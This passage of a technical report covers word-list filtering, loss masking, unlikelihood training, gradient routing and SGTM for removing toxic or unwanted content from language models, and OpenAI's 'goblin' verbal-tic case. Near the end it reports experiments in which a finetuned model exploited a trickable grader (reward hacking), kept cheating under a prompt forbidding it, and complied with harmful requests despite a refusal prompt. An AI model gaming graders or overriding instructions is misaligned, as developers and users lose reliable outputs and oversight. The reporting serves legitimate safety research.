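These figures aren't comparable with Gehman and colleagues' results, because unmodified GPT-2 scores 67% on toxic prompts here and 88% in theirs. Within the table, adding the list loss to SGEAT lowered toxicity without reducing fluency. The resulting model predicted ordinary web text slightly better than SGEAT alone did, though worse than the original GPT-2.

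The two SGEAT rows with the ban are the most informative about near-synonyms, because neither model can write a listed word while the ban is on. On toxic prompts, the model trained against the list produced toxic text 18.71% of the time, compared with 27.05% for the model that wasn't. That difference has to come from text without the banned words. Training against the list therefore seems to have suppressed some unlisted toxic language too, as one would expect if listed and unlisted words share representations.

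The comparison isn't a clean test of substitution, because plurals and other forms missing from the list could account for part of the difference. The list loss also trained on toxic outputs that SGEAT discards. On non-toxic prompts, the model trained with the list loss did slightly worse under the ban, at 6.55% against 6.17%. Nobody counted individual words, so some near-synonyms may have become more frequent even though toxicity fell overall.

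### Hate in ordinary words and altered spellings

With both the list loss and the ban, almost one toxic prompt in five still led to a toxic continuation, partly because much hostile language doesn't use words anybody would put on a list.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short test sentences, to find out which kinds of hate speech go undetected by classifiers. They chose the kinds from earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Each of the 29 tests isolates one kind. Of the 2,563 hateful sentences, 144 test slurs and 140 test swearwords. Most of the rest use ordinary language, for example by saying that a group of people belongs in a zoo. A perfect list of slurs and swearwords would catch only about 11% of the hateful sentences. This isn't an estimate of how much online hate a list would catch, because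 the tests are similar in size regardless of how common each kind is online.

Röttger and colleagues tested classifiers, not plain word lists, but the results for one commercial product, SiftNinja, look a lot like those of a word list. The table compares SiftNinja with Perspective API.

| Test sentences | SiftNinja correct | Perspective API correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with a slur | 50.0% | 66.0% |
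| Hateful by implication | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Hateful, with spaces inside a word ("k i l l") | 22.5% | 74.0% |
| Hateful, with digits for letters ("sh1t") | 16.2% | 68.2% |
| Harmless, with a word that can also be a slur ("this queer feeling") | 33.3% | 63.3% |
| Harmless, with a slur the speaker has reclaimed | 18.5% | 28.4% |

SiftNinja detected half the slurs but almost none of the hate expressed without them, and it flagged most harmless uses of the same words. It may work from a word list, but this is a guess because Röttger and colleagues could only see its outputs. Perspective API did much better on implied hate and altered spellings, but it still flagged 72% of the sentences with reclaimed slurs.

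Exact matching misses any altered spelling that isn't on the list, so a list with "id1ot" also needs "idi0t", "i d i o t" and so on. This is less of a problem when finetuning labels mark the model's own outputs, because a model seldom alters spellings unless a prompt or a word ban encourages it.

General-purpose language models now catch much of what word lists miss. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), ChatGPT recognised 99.3% of English sentences with hateful slurs, 97.1% of those with implied hate and all of those with spaces inside words. It was much worse at recognising harmless text. It correctly passed only 41.0% of the English sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it, and only 1.4% of the Arabic ones. These results are for a 2023 model, and later ones may do better.

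### Why a longer list removes more harmless text

People usually list the clearest insults first, so the near-synonyms still missing from a word list tend to be ambiguous. "Clown", "tool", "pig" and "git" can all be insults like "idiot", but they usually refer to a circus performer, an implement, an animal and a program for managing code. Adding them to the list would therefore flag mostly harmless uses.

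Suppose a set of comments contains 1,000 harmful words, and somebody extends a list in two steps. All the numbers are invented.

| List | Harmful uses flagged | Harmless uses flagged | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear insults | 600 | 60 | 60% | 91% |
| Plus ambiguous words such as "clown" | 700 | 960 | 70% | 42% |
| Plus identity terms that some people use as insults | 750 | 2,960 | 75% | 20% |

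The first extension catches 100 more harmful uses and flags 900 more harmless ones. The second catches 50 more harmful uses and flags 2,000 more harmless ones, nearly all of them people mentioning their own or someone else's identity.

Real word lists have flagged harmless words. Ngo and colleagues adapted a list that flagged "asian" and "canadian" until they removed words that simply identify people. They also searched a standard language benchmark for words that are common on blocklists, and found "moron" and "scum" but also "abortion", "welfare" and "suicide". One matching sentence was a mild statement that a person can be a good Christian in a country where abortion is legal. Their own list matched 2.3% of the benchmark's examples.

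Filtering out every document that contains a listed word makes such errors more costly, because one match removes the whole document. If a fraction $r$ of the words in harmless text are on the list, and matches occur independently, a harmless document of $n$ words passes the filter with probability $(1-r)^n$. The next table shows the probability that the filter removes it.

| Length of harmless document | One word in 100,000 on the list | One word in 10,000 on the list |
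|---|---|---|
| 400 words | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 1,400 words | 1.4% | 13% |
| 50,000 words | 39% | 99% |

Adding a few common near-synonyms to the list can easily raise the rate of matches tenfold, which would remove almost every book from the corpus. In practice, listed words cluster in certain documents, such as medical advice or fiction with swearing in the dialogue, so the losses would be smaller but would fall more heavily on those documents.

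Wrong removals would also affect some speakers more than others. Dodge and colleagues point out that a reclaimed slur is less offensive when a member of the group it refers to uses it. Adding every variant of that slur to a word list catches more abuse from outsiders but also deletes more of the group's own conversation. No choice of entries avoids this tradeoff, because the harmful and harmless uses are spelled the same.

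In finetuning, a wrong match does less damage at first because it affects one token rather than a whole document. But the update can also affect related words. If training against "idiot" lowers the probability of "moron", then wrongly training against "gay" in a harmless sentence might also make a model less likely to write "lesbian", though no study in this report measured that.

Ngo and colleagues suggest using a narrow word list for the clearest cases and a likelihood filter for the rest, so that text which discusses or opposes hate is more likely to be kept. Judging by their evaluators' figures, this would require a much more precise likelihood filter than theirs.

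### Should training data be clean at all?

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) questions whether removing toxic text from pretraining data helps if developers are going to finetune the model anyway. The researchers trained copies of Olmo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. 4chan's share of the data ranged from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, had the models continue 3,000 of Gehman and colleagues' prompts, and used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

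| Further training | Toxicity, no 4chan text | Toxicity, 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Supervised finetuning | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| DPO | 29.67 | 13.02 |

Before any further training, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained only on C4. After DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers, it was less than half as toxic as the C4-only model. Raising the share of forum text above roughly 10% to 15% made the final result worse again.

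Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on little toxic text never forms a clear internal representation of it, so later training has nothing precise to suppress. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations and found that toxic text was easier to recognise in the model trained on 25% forum text. Of the 50 tokens whose output vectors lay closest to the direction separating toxic from harmless text, about 11 were toxic words in that model, compared with about 6 in the model trained on C4 alone.

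If a model represents many insults along one shared direction, training against the flagged ones is more likely to suppress the unflagged ones too. Using a word list to remove insults from pretraining data might therefore make later finetuning depend more on complete labels. This is an inference from the geometry, since Li and colleagues measured overall toxicity and didn't test flagging only some of the harmful words.

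The experiment's "clean" corpus had already been filtered with the word list, so the experiment is a fair test of training on list-filtered text. But adding 4chan data puts back abuse without the medical pages, legal documents and African-American English that the list also deleted, so it doesn't undo the filter. The models were also small and were trained on at most 26 billion tokens, far fewer than commercial models are.

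More recent filters rely less on fixed lists, but the 2026 review by Stranisci and colleagues suggests these filters still remove a lot of text that people would keep. A token-level filter like Rathi and Radford's doesn't delete a whole page because of one word, but it depends on a classifier, which also makes mistakes.

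## How many labelling errors can training tolerate?

The damage from a labelling error depends on what training does with flagged and unflagged tokens. Filtering and loss masking can tolerate many false flags, but the model still learns from every harmful token the labels miss. With the unlikelihood loss, false flags also do damage, because they train the model against harmless words. In small experiments, a method that confines what the model learns from flagged text to a removable part of the network worked even when 40% of the labels were missing.

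### What carries over from pretraining

Most experiments that vary label quality do so in pretraining. Each kind of labelling error should push a model in the same direction in finetuning as in pretraining, because both use the same losses.

The size of the effect may be very different in safety finetuning. Filtering during pretraining prevents the model from learning something, but a model that reaches safety finetuning already knows both "idiot" and "moron". Rathi and Radford, who filtered medical text token by token, found that masking was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training than when it ran throughout. Finetuning comes later still, so masking at that stage probably can't remove what a model knows, though it can change which words the model tends to use.

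Medical knowledge may also be easier to isolate than insults. Rathi and Radford point out that filtering out medical text removes most of the medical vocabulary from training, while the words in toxic text also appear in harmless text that remains.

The TNT experiments suggest that finetuning can work to some extent with imperfect labels. But Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the training with more or less accurate labels, so their results don't show how much the errors reduced the benefit.

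### Removing medicine from the training data

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared three ways of keeping the models from learning medicine. Document filtering deletes whole pages. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original.

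An unfiltered model would need less than one 7,000th of the compute used to train the largest model with token removal to predict medical articles equally well. For document filtering, the figure was about one 30th. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and had no effect on subjects further from medicine.

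Document filtering did worse because medical tokens are scattered across the web. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and about half the tokens in them weren't medical.

The filtered models still answered medical questions. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media" as the cause, while the document-filtered model still mentioned contaminated food. With the right words removed from training, the model wrote something else that sounded plausible instead of leaving a gap.

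### What happened when the labels got worse

The 7,000-fold slowdown came from imperfect labels. Rathi and Radford produced them in four steps:

1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a language model's internal activity into features, and used other language models to identify 600 features related to medicine.
2. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of those features.
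3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
4. They trained a smaller classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole corpus.

The classifier's F1 on web pages was 89.4%, and it disagreed with the feature-based labels on about 11% of tokens. The best system in the toxic-span competition scored about 71%, but its targets came from people's highlights, which are less consistent than labels produced by a fixed procedure.

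To test worse labels, they flipped a random share of the classifier's decisions, from medical to harmless or the reverse. If the classifier is right with probability $a$ and a share $r$ of its labels is flipped, the new error rate is

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

With $a$ at 0.89, flipping 10% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Small increases just above 11% made filtering much less effective, while increases at high error rates made less difference. The original 11% may also have weakened filtering, since among several classifiers each set to flag exactly 20% of tokens, the more accurate ones were better filters.

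Flipping labels at random creates both missed tokens and false flags. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tokens are medical and the labels start out perfect. Flipping 10% of the labels in each group leaves 20 medical tokens unflagged and flags 80 harmless ones, which gives 90% coverage and 69% precision. The 20 missed tokens probably do more to restore medical ability than the 80 false flags, because the model learns medicine from the missed tokens.

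Random errors are also a poor way to simulate a missing near-synonym. A filter with 10% of its labels flipped at random still catches about nine in ten of the uses of each medical term that it caught before, whereas labels that never flag "moron" miss every use of that word.

### Flagging more text to miss less

A developer with a poor classifier can lower the score at which the classifier flags a token. This catches more of the unwanted text but also more harmless text. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that flagged between 3% and 50% of all tokens, using loss masking and models of up to 521 million parameters. As the models grew, flagging more tokens gave a better trade-off between predicting medical text poorly, the intended result, and predicting general text well. But it made every model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

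They explain that an aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and most of the other text, but a large enough model can still learn what it needs from the ordinary text that remains. Finetuning has much less text to spare, so this strategy may do more harm there. Lowering the threshold can also catch a missed word such as "moron" only if the classifier gives it a reasonably high score. The strategy doesn't work with a word list, which has no threshold to lower.

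Precise labels mattered less for training the classifier than for filtering. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents, and every token took the label of its sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens. Models trained on the data these classifiers filtered were also marginally worse, and the gap grew with scale.

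In another test, the researchers trained a weak classifier on top of a 13-million-parameter model and used its labels to train a stronger one on top of a 224-million-parameter model. The stronger classifier was better than the weak one at labelling tokens but worse at labelling documents. A classifier trained on flawed token labels can therefore correct some of their mistakes. This test doesn't show whether it would learn to flag a word that its training labels *always* mark as harmless.

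It's also uncertain whether larger models tolerate more errors. Rathi and Radford found that filtering improved with scale, but they warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that the filter misses. A larger corpus contains more missed examples at the same error rate.

### What false flags do to a penalty

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of masking with a penalty on the same toxic text. They continued pretraining OLMo 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on 4 billion tokens, of which 212 million (about 5%) came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Based on the classifier scores described earlier, 97 million of those 212 million tokens came from harmless sentences, 81 million from possibly toxic ones and 34 million from definitely toxic ones.

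The table shows each model's perplexity after training, measured on harmless Reddit text that it hadn't seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. All the models that used Reddit text trained normally on the harmless sentences.

| Training | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Reddit text | Left out | Left out | 18.78 |
| Harmless sentences only | Left out | Left out | 17.19 |
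| Ordinary training | Trained normally | Trained normally | 17.41 |
| Loss masking | Masked | Masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | Trained normally | Penalised | 17.91 |

The ordinary and unlikelihood models differ only in how they treat the 34 million definitely toxic tokens. Penalising those tokens raised perplexity from 17.41 to 17.91. The masking model was trained with more than three times as many tokens flagged, yet it predicted harmless Reddit text best. None of the methods noticeably changed how well the model predicted its usual training text.

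Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushed the model away from Reddit's style in general. This is likely because the labels apply to whole sentences and so flag all the ordinary words in a toxic sentence. The unlikelihood gradient worsens the problem by lowering a flagged token's logit in proportion to the token's current probability, as derived earlier, so it suppresses the most predictable words most strongly.

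Suppose the labels flag all of "You are such a moron", and the model gives these invented probabilities to the words after "You":

| Flagged word | Probability | Relative push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| "are" | 0.50 | 25 |
| "such" | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| "a" | 0.80 | 40 |
| "moron" | 0.02 | 1 |

The penalty pushes "a" down 40 times as hard as "moron", and less than 2% of the total push falls on the insult. Masking the same sentence only removes some training on predicting common words, which the model gets from plenty of other text.

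The unlikelihood model trained normally on the possibly toxic tokens, but it still wrote much less toxic text than the model that trained normally on everything, so penalising the clearest cases was worthwhile even with incomplete labels. When the researchers varied the amount of Reddit text, up to 320 million tokens, masking handled the larger amounts better than unlikelihood did, though they ran each setting only once.

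### When the replacement is a pronoun

Wang and colleagues also tested their method in finetuning, with names in place of toxic words. They finetuned OLMo 1B on answers about the invented authors in TOFU, flagging only the authors' names. They wanted the model to be able to give facts about an author without writing the author's name.

| Finetuning | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
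|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary training | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The original model often copied the name from the question. After masking or penalties, the model mostly used "he" or "she", or left out the subject. For example, ordinary finetuning produced "Vasquez's meticulous research" and masking produced "his meticulous research".

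Here, finetuning measurably led the model to replace names with pronouns, as the researchers wanted. Masking achieved this without penalizing any name. With the names masked, the pronouns in the training answers were the model's main examples of how to refer to an author.

The replacement was harmless because the unflagged alternatives were harmless. If the labels had covered only surnames, ordinary training on the first names would probably have taught the model to write "Jaime" instead of "Vasquez". An unflagged insult could replace a flagged one in the same way. The researchers didn't vary the share of names they flagged, so the experiment doesn't show how many names the labels can miss before this happens.

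Both methods also produced fewer fully correct answers than ordinary finetuning, even when the labels targeted only names. Training a model to avoid certain words can therefore lead to fewer correct answers, even when the replacement words are acceptable.

### Keeping flagged knowledge in one place

Filtering and masking do nothing about harmful text that the labels miss. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tried to limit the damage by making flagged examples mainly update a chosen group of parameters during training. Deleting that group afterwards should remove what it learned.

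Unflagged examples can still update the whole network, so one might expect a missed example to teach the remaining parameters as usual. Cloud and colleagues propose that this happens less than expected because of an effect they call absorption:

1. Training on the flagged examples builds features in the chosen parameters that are useful for a broader kind of text.
2. These parameters stay active when the model reads unflagged text of the same kind, so they already help to predict it.
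3. The remaining prediction error is smaller, which leaves the other parameters with less to learn from that text.

In one test, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model and confined the updates for predicting the token "California" to a single dimension of the model's internal state across its middle layers. When they ranked tokens by how strongly their output vectors pointed along that dimension, "California" came first, but the top ten also included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida", which they had never singled out.

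A virology test comes closer to the case of flagging "idiot" and measuring the effect on "moron". Cloud and colleagues chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "bacteria" and "vaccine", and confined what a 0.7-billion-parameter model learned from predicting them to a chosen set of parameters. Deleting those parameters at first hurt performance on all text, and even more on ordinary text than on virology text. The researchers then trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair it, and on two virology examples to see how easily the knowledge returned.

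After this, the loss on virology text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher for ordinary text. Without the 20 chosen tokens, the increase for virology text was still 0.171, so the effect reached words that nobody had flagged. But 0.171 is an average over all the other words in virology texts, so it could hide a near-synonym that became easier to predict.

They also trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees, varying the share of those stories that were labelled. Whenever some lacked labels, gradient routing removed more of this ability than filtering did. It also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and this damage grew with the amount of text they confined.

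A rival method in the same test supports the explanation. It used separate modules for flagged and unflagged text. The module for flagged text was inactive whenever the model read unflagged text, so it couldn't learn anything from forest stories that had no label. Deleting that module worked only when every forest story was labelled.

Missing labels can do more harm when training rewards the unlabelled cases. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a small grid. In some episodes the reward didn't depend on which of the two it reached, and the agent could tell in advance when this might happen. An agent trained on every episode learned to avoid labelled ghosts and go to nearby unlabelled ones. With gradient routing, labelling 5% of the squares worked about as well as labelling 30% did with the other methods.

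### How much leaks from the missed labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It sorts training text into three groups:

- Text labelled as unwanted updates only the removable parameters.
- Text labelled with confidence as acceptable trains the model with the removable parameters switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
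- All other text, including unwanted text that the labels missed, trains the whole network normally.

After training, the researchers set the removable parameters to zero. In their first experiment, they used children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer of a 64-million-parameter model for Spanish. They moved different shares of the Spanish text into the unlabelled group.

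They measured the result as leakage, which compares the model with ordinary models that saw known amounts of Spanish:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to predict Spanish equally well}}{\text{Spanish tokens the labels missed}}$$

When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage in this model stayed between 0.5% and 2% when the labels missed up to 40% of the Spanish text. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

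Shilov and colleagues checked for absorption by measuring which parameters new, unlabelled text would change in a model trained with perfect labels. Spanish text mostly changed the removable parameters, as expected. But the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, which doesn't fit well with such low leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

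Spanish is probably an easy case because it differs from English in almost every word, so a model can easily select which parameters to use. But "moron" and "legend" can fill the same place in a sentence, and the prefix doesn't indicate which will come next.

The second experiment used Wikipedia, where biology facts also appear in articles on other subjects. It compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The figures show how much less compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to match each method's performance at predicting each kind of text. The best result is a high figure for biology and low figures for other subjects.

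| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did. The filtered models did better than SGTM on general knowledge, partly because the compute saved on biology was used to train them on more general articles. They therefore also outperformed the unfiltered model on general knowledge, which is why their figures are negative.

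Shilov and colleagues also varied missed labels and false flags together in the Spanish experiment. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did whenever coverage was below 100%. Its advantage was largest at roughly 40% to 80% coverage, where the estimates for toxic-span labels mostly fall. But SGTM usually predicted English less well than filtering did, and this gap was largest when the labels were good.

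Developers cannot simply use gradient routing or SGTM at the finetuning stage, because by then a model's knowledge of insults is spread across its parameters. Shilov and colleagues mention a related method, Redirection for Erasing Memory, that moves unwanted knowledge into newly added neurons after training. They report that it still worked when only half the harmful examples had labels.

### Missed labels compared with false flags

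The table summarises how the two errors affect each method. The entries for TNT are deduced from its loss function, because Zhang and colleagues didn't vary label quality.

| Method | Effect of a missed label | Effect of a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | The model learns from the harmful text | The model loses a whole document |
| Loss masking, with ordinary training elsewhere | Training reinforces the harmful token | The model loses one training example |
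| Unlikelihood, with ordinary training elsewhere | Training reinforces the harmful token | Training pushes down a harmless token, hardest if it is common |
| TNT with its full target | Training holds the harmful token at its original probability | Training aims for zero probability for a harmless token after that prefix |
| Gradient routing and SGTM | The removable parameters may absorb much of the harmful text | The model loses some harmless knowledge when those parameters go |

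For loss masking, missed labels are usually a bigger problem than false flags, so it makes sense to flag doubtful tokens. Penalties need more care, because a false flag under the unlikelihood loss can do more damage than a missed insult, especially if the flagged word is common and the insult is rare. TNT limits the damage at unflagged positions, but a false flag still trains the model to avoid a good word.

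Developers can use different labels for masking and for penalising. *DETER*, which filters medical text out of pretraining and also trains the model against some of it, notes that the best text to penalise may differ from the text to remove. Wang and colleagues' results support this, since masking worked with a threshold of 0.0001 and the penalty worked better with one of 0.99. Developers could therefore penalise the clear insults, mask the doubtful words, and train normally on the rest. *DETER* doesn't test how its results change with classifier quality.

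Better labels may not remove all the unwanted output. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on data from which a classifier had removed every image it judged unsafe, and they still produced some unsafe images. The paper attributes this mainly to the models' ability to combine safe elements into something unsafe, rather than to images the classifier missed. Finetuning on images that four separate judges all considered safe then raised the rate of unsafe output in every model.

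## How does an unwanted habit spread beyond the words first noticed?

The experiments on labelling errors began with a known category of unwanted text, such as medical articles or Spanish stories, and varied how much of it was labelled. The developers of a deployed chatbot may notice only an odd word or two, without yet knowing what wider habit the words belong to. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case in unusual detail. The first two words anyone checked were "goblin" and "gremlin".

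### From two words to six

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Since the launch, the frequency of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

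A few months later, with GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common. A second investigation traced many of them to "Nerdy", a personality users could choose in ChatGPT. Its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, described a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

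The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One of the scores was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems and found that those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to get a higher style score in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. It had unintentionally rewarded the words along with the style it wanted.

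OpenAI then searched the finetuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It investigated further and also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". It looked at "frog" too, but most uses were legitimate.

A list of near-synonyms for "goblin" might have included "troll" and "ogre", which are fairly close in meaning, but hardly anyone would have thought to add "pigeon". The model used these words in a similar way in its jokes. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including one that describes ovens as "filthy little goblins". Another mentions a "digital swamp creature", which contains none of the six words.

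If OpenAI had responded in November by finetuning with only "goblin" and "gremlin" labeled as unwanted, ordinary likelihood training on the other tokens would have reinforced "raccoon" and "pigeon" wherever they appeared. The other creatures were probably part of the original habit rather than substitutes for suppressed goblins, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause. OpenAI doesn't give their frequencies or report whether any of them became more common after it acted against goblins.

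### Penalising a word while rewarding the style

Rewarding a style pushes a model towards substitute words more strongly than the losses described earlier. Unlikelihood and TNT redistribute the probability that a flagged word loses. If developers penalise "goblin" but keep rewarding playful metaphors, training also raises the probability of "raccoon" directly.

A small calculation shows the difference. Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $p_0$ is the original model's probability for a word, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the probabilities that score best overall are

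$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{\sum_y p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Suppose that at a point where a joke could go, the original model writes "goblin" 2% of the time, "raccoon" 1% of the time and something plain otherwise. The style reward adds 2 points for either word, the penalty on "goblin" subtracts 5, and $\beta$ is 1. These numbers are invented.

| Training | "Goblin" | "Raccoon" | Something plain |
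|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Style reward | 12.4% | 6.2% | 81.4% |
| Style reward and penalty on "goblin" | 0.1% | 7.1% | 92.8% |

The penalty almost eliminates "goblin" and cuts the total rate of creature words from 18.6% to 7.2%. But creature words are still more than twice as common as in the original model, and "raccoon" is seven times as common. Most of the rise in "raccoon" comes from the style reward, and penalising "goblin" then raises it from 6.2% to 7.1%. Removing the style reward before training would have kept both words at their original rates, even if nobody had noticed the rise in "raccoon".

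### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. But as goblins and gremlins became more common in those responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the prompt. They remained far more common under the prompt, because if both rates triple, for example, the ratio between them stays the same.

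OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training, and described a feedback loop that can strengthen such a habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often.
4. Developers reuse the model's answers as finetuning data.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

Finetuning on the reused answers can spread the word to other settings, because those answers may appear in training without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the spread came from this reuse and how much from the reinforcement learning itself.

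Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the spread on a small scale. They had a language model answer ordinary questions with the word "goblin" in every answer, then finetuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the answers. Every training example used the same system prompt. They then counted how often the finetuned models used the word under that prompt and under others.

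The system prompt used in training strongly affected how far the habit spread to other prompts. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. Training under a persona called Playful Mentor confined the habit much more, with a goblin rate 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others.

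To explain the spread, Zhao and colleagues propose that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant it imitates without special instructions, influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default would therefore change behaviour everywhere, while training under a very different prompt would mostly change a separate, local persona. To test this, they trained 120 models on goblins and three other behaviours, and measured how far each training prompt moved the original model's internal state from its default. Behaviours trained under more distant prompts tended to spread less, with average correlations between distance and narrowness of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

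The habit learned under the Nerdy prompt spread to other prompts, although this account suggests it would stay there, since Nerdy sounds a lot like Playful Mentor. Earlier training may explain why. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblins with no system prompt, the habit spread almost everywhere after a second round of goblin training under other prompts. The first round cut the average gap between the training prompt and the rest from 63.5 points to 4.8, partly because it had already taught the habit outside the second round's prompts. But it also cut the gap from 20.7 points to 7.4 when the second round taught a different behaviour, agreeing with users' wrong answers.

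OpenAI's feedback loop resembles this two-stage training if the reused answers taught the habit without the Nerdy prompt. This is only a possible explanation, because Zhao and colleagues used much smaller models and taught the word directly. They also counted only "goblin", so their experiment doesn't show whether words like "gremlin" or "raccoon" spread with it.

Zhao and colleagues largely confined the habit to the training prompt without using a list of creatures. They added a penalty for changing the model's answers when there was no system prompt. Llama's goblin rate under the other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while its rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 64.0%.

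In reinforcement learning, a similar penalty also prevented the unwanted behaviour under the training prompt. The researchers trained Qwen on programming problems with a grader that could be tricked into accepting wrong solutions. With standard training, the model exploited the grader in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the test prompt. With the penalty, the highest rate was 0.2%, and the model kept most of its improvement in accuracy.

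### What OpenAI's fixes achieved

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. Nerdy accounted for about two thirds of goblin mentions, so retiring it could remove at most about that share. Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking afterwards. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5 started training too early for this increase to show whether the changes to the reward and the data worked.

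Like other word lists, a filter for creature words can also block legitimate uses, such as answering a question about raccoons in the attic. The result for "frog" is a good reason to check how the model uses each word before adding it to the filter.

OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex, its programming tool. According to Mother Jones, the instruction was never to talk about any of the six creatures "or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. This covers creatures that nobody had listed and allows harmless uses, which a plain word list can't do. However, it works only if the model follows it, and it leaves the trained habit in the weights.

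Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a trained behaviour can partly survive a contrary instruction. They finetuned Qwen to comply with harmful requests, and it complied with all of them when there was no system prompt. A system prompt telling it to refuse cut compliance to 26.2%, but the original model had complied with none of the requests. In the programming experiment, the model trained without the penalty still cheated in 53.6% of its answers under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. These tests used a 4-billion-parameter model, and larger models may follow such instructions more reliably.

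There is little public evidence on whether later models still have the goblin habit. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence up to 1 October 2026 and finds few comparable measurements for the newest releases. It mentions a September note from OpenAI on stock terminology and awkward phrasing in GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which is a broader problem than goblins. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes a different habit in a later model, whose final answers on long tasks can include jargon and abbreviations from its reasoning. OpenAI again suggests a prompt instruction. Neither account shows whether the filtering stopped the goblins or which words, if any, replaced them.

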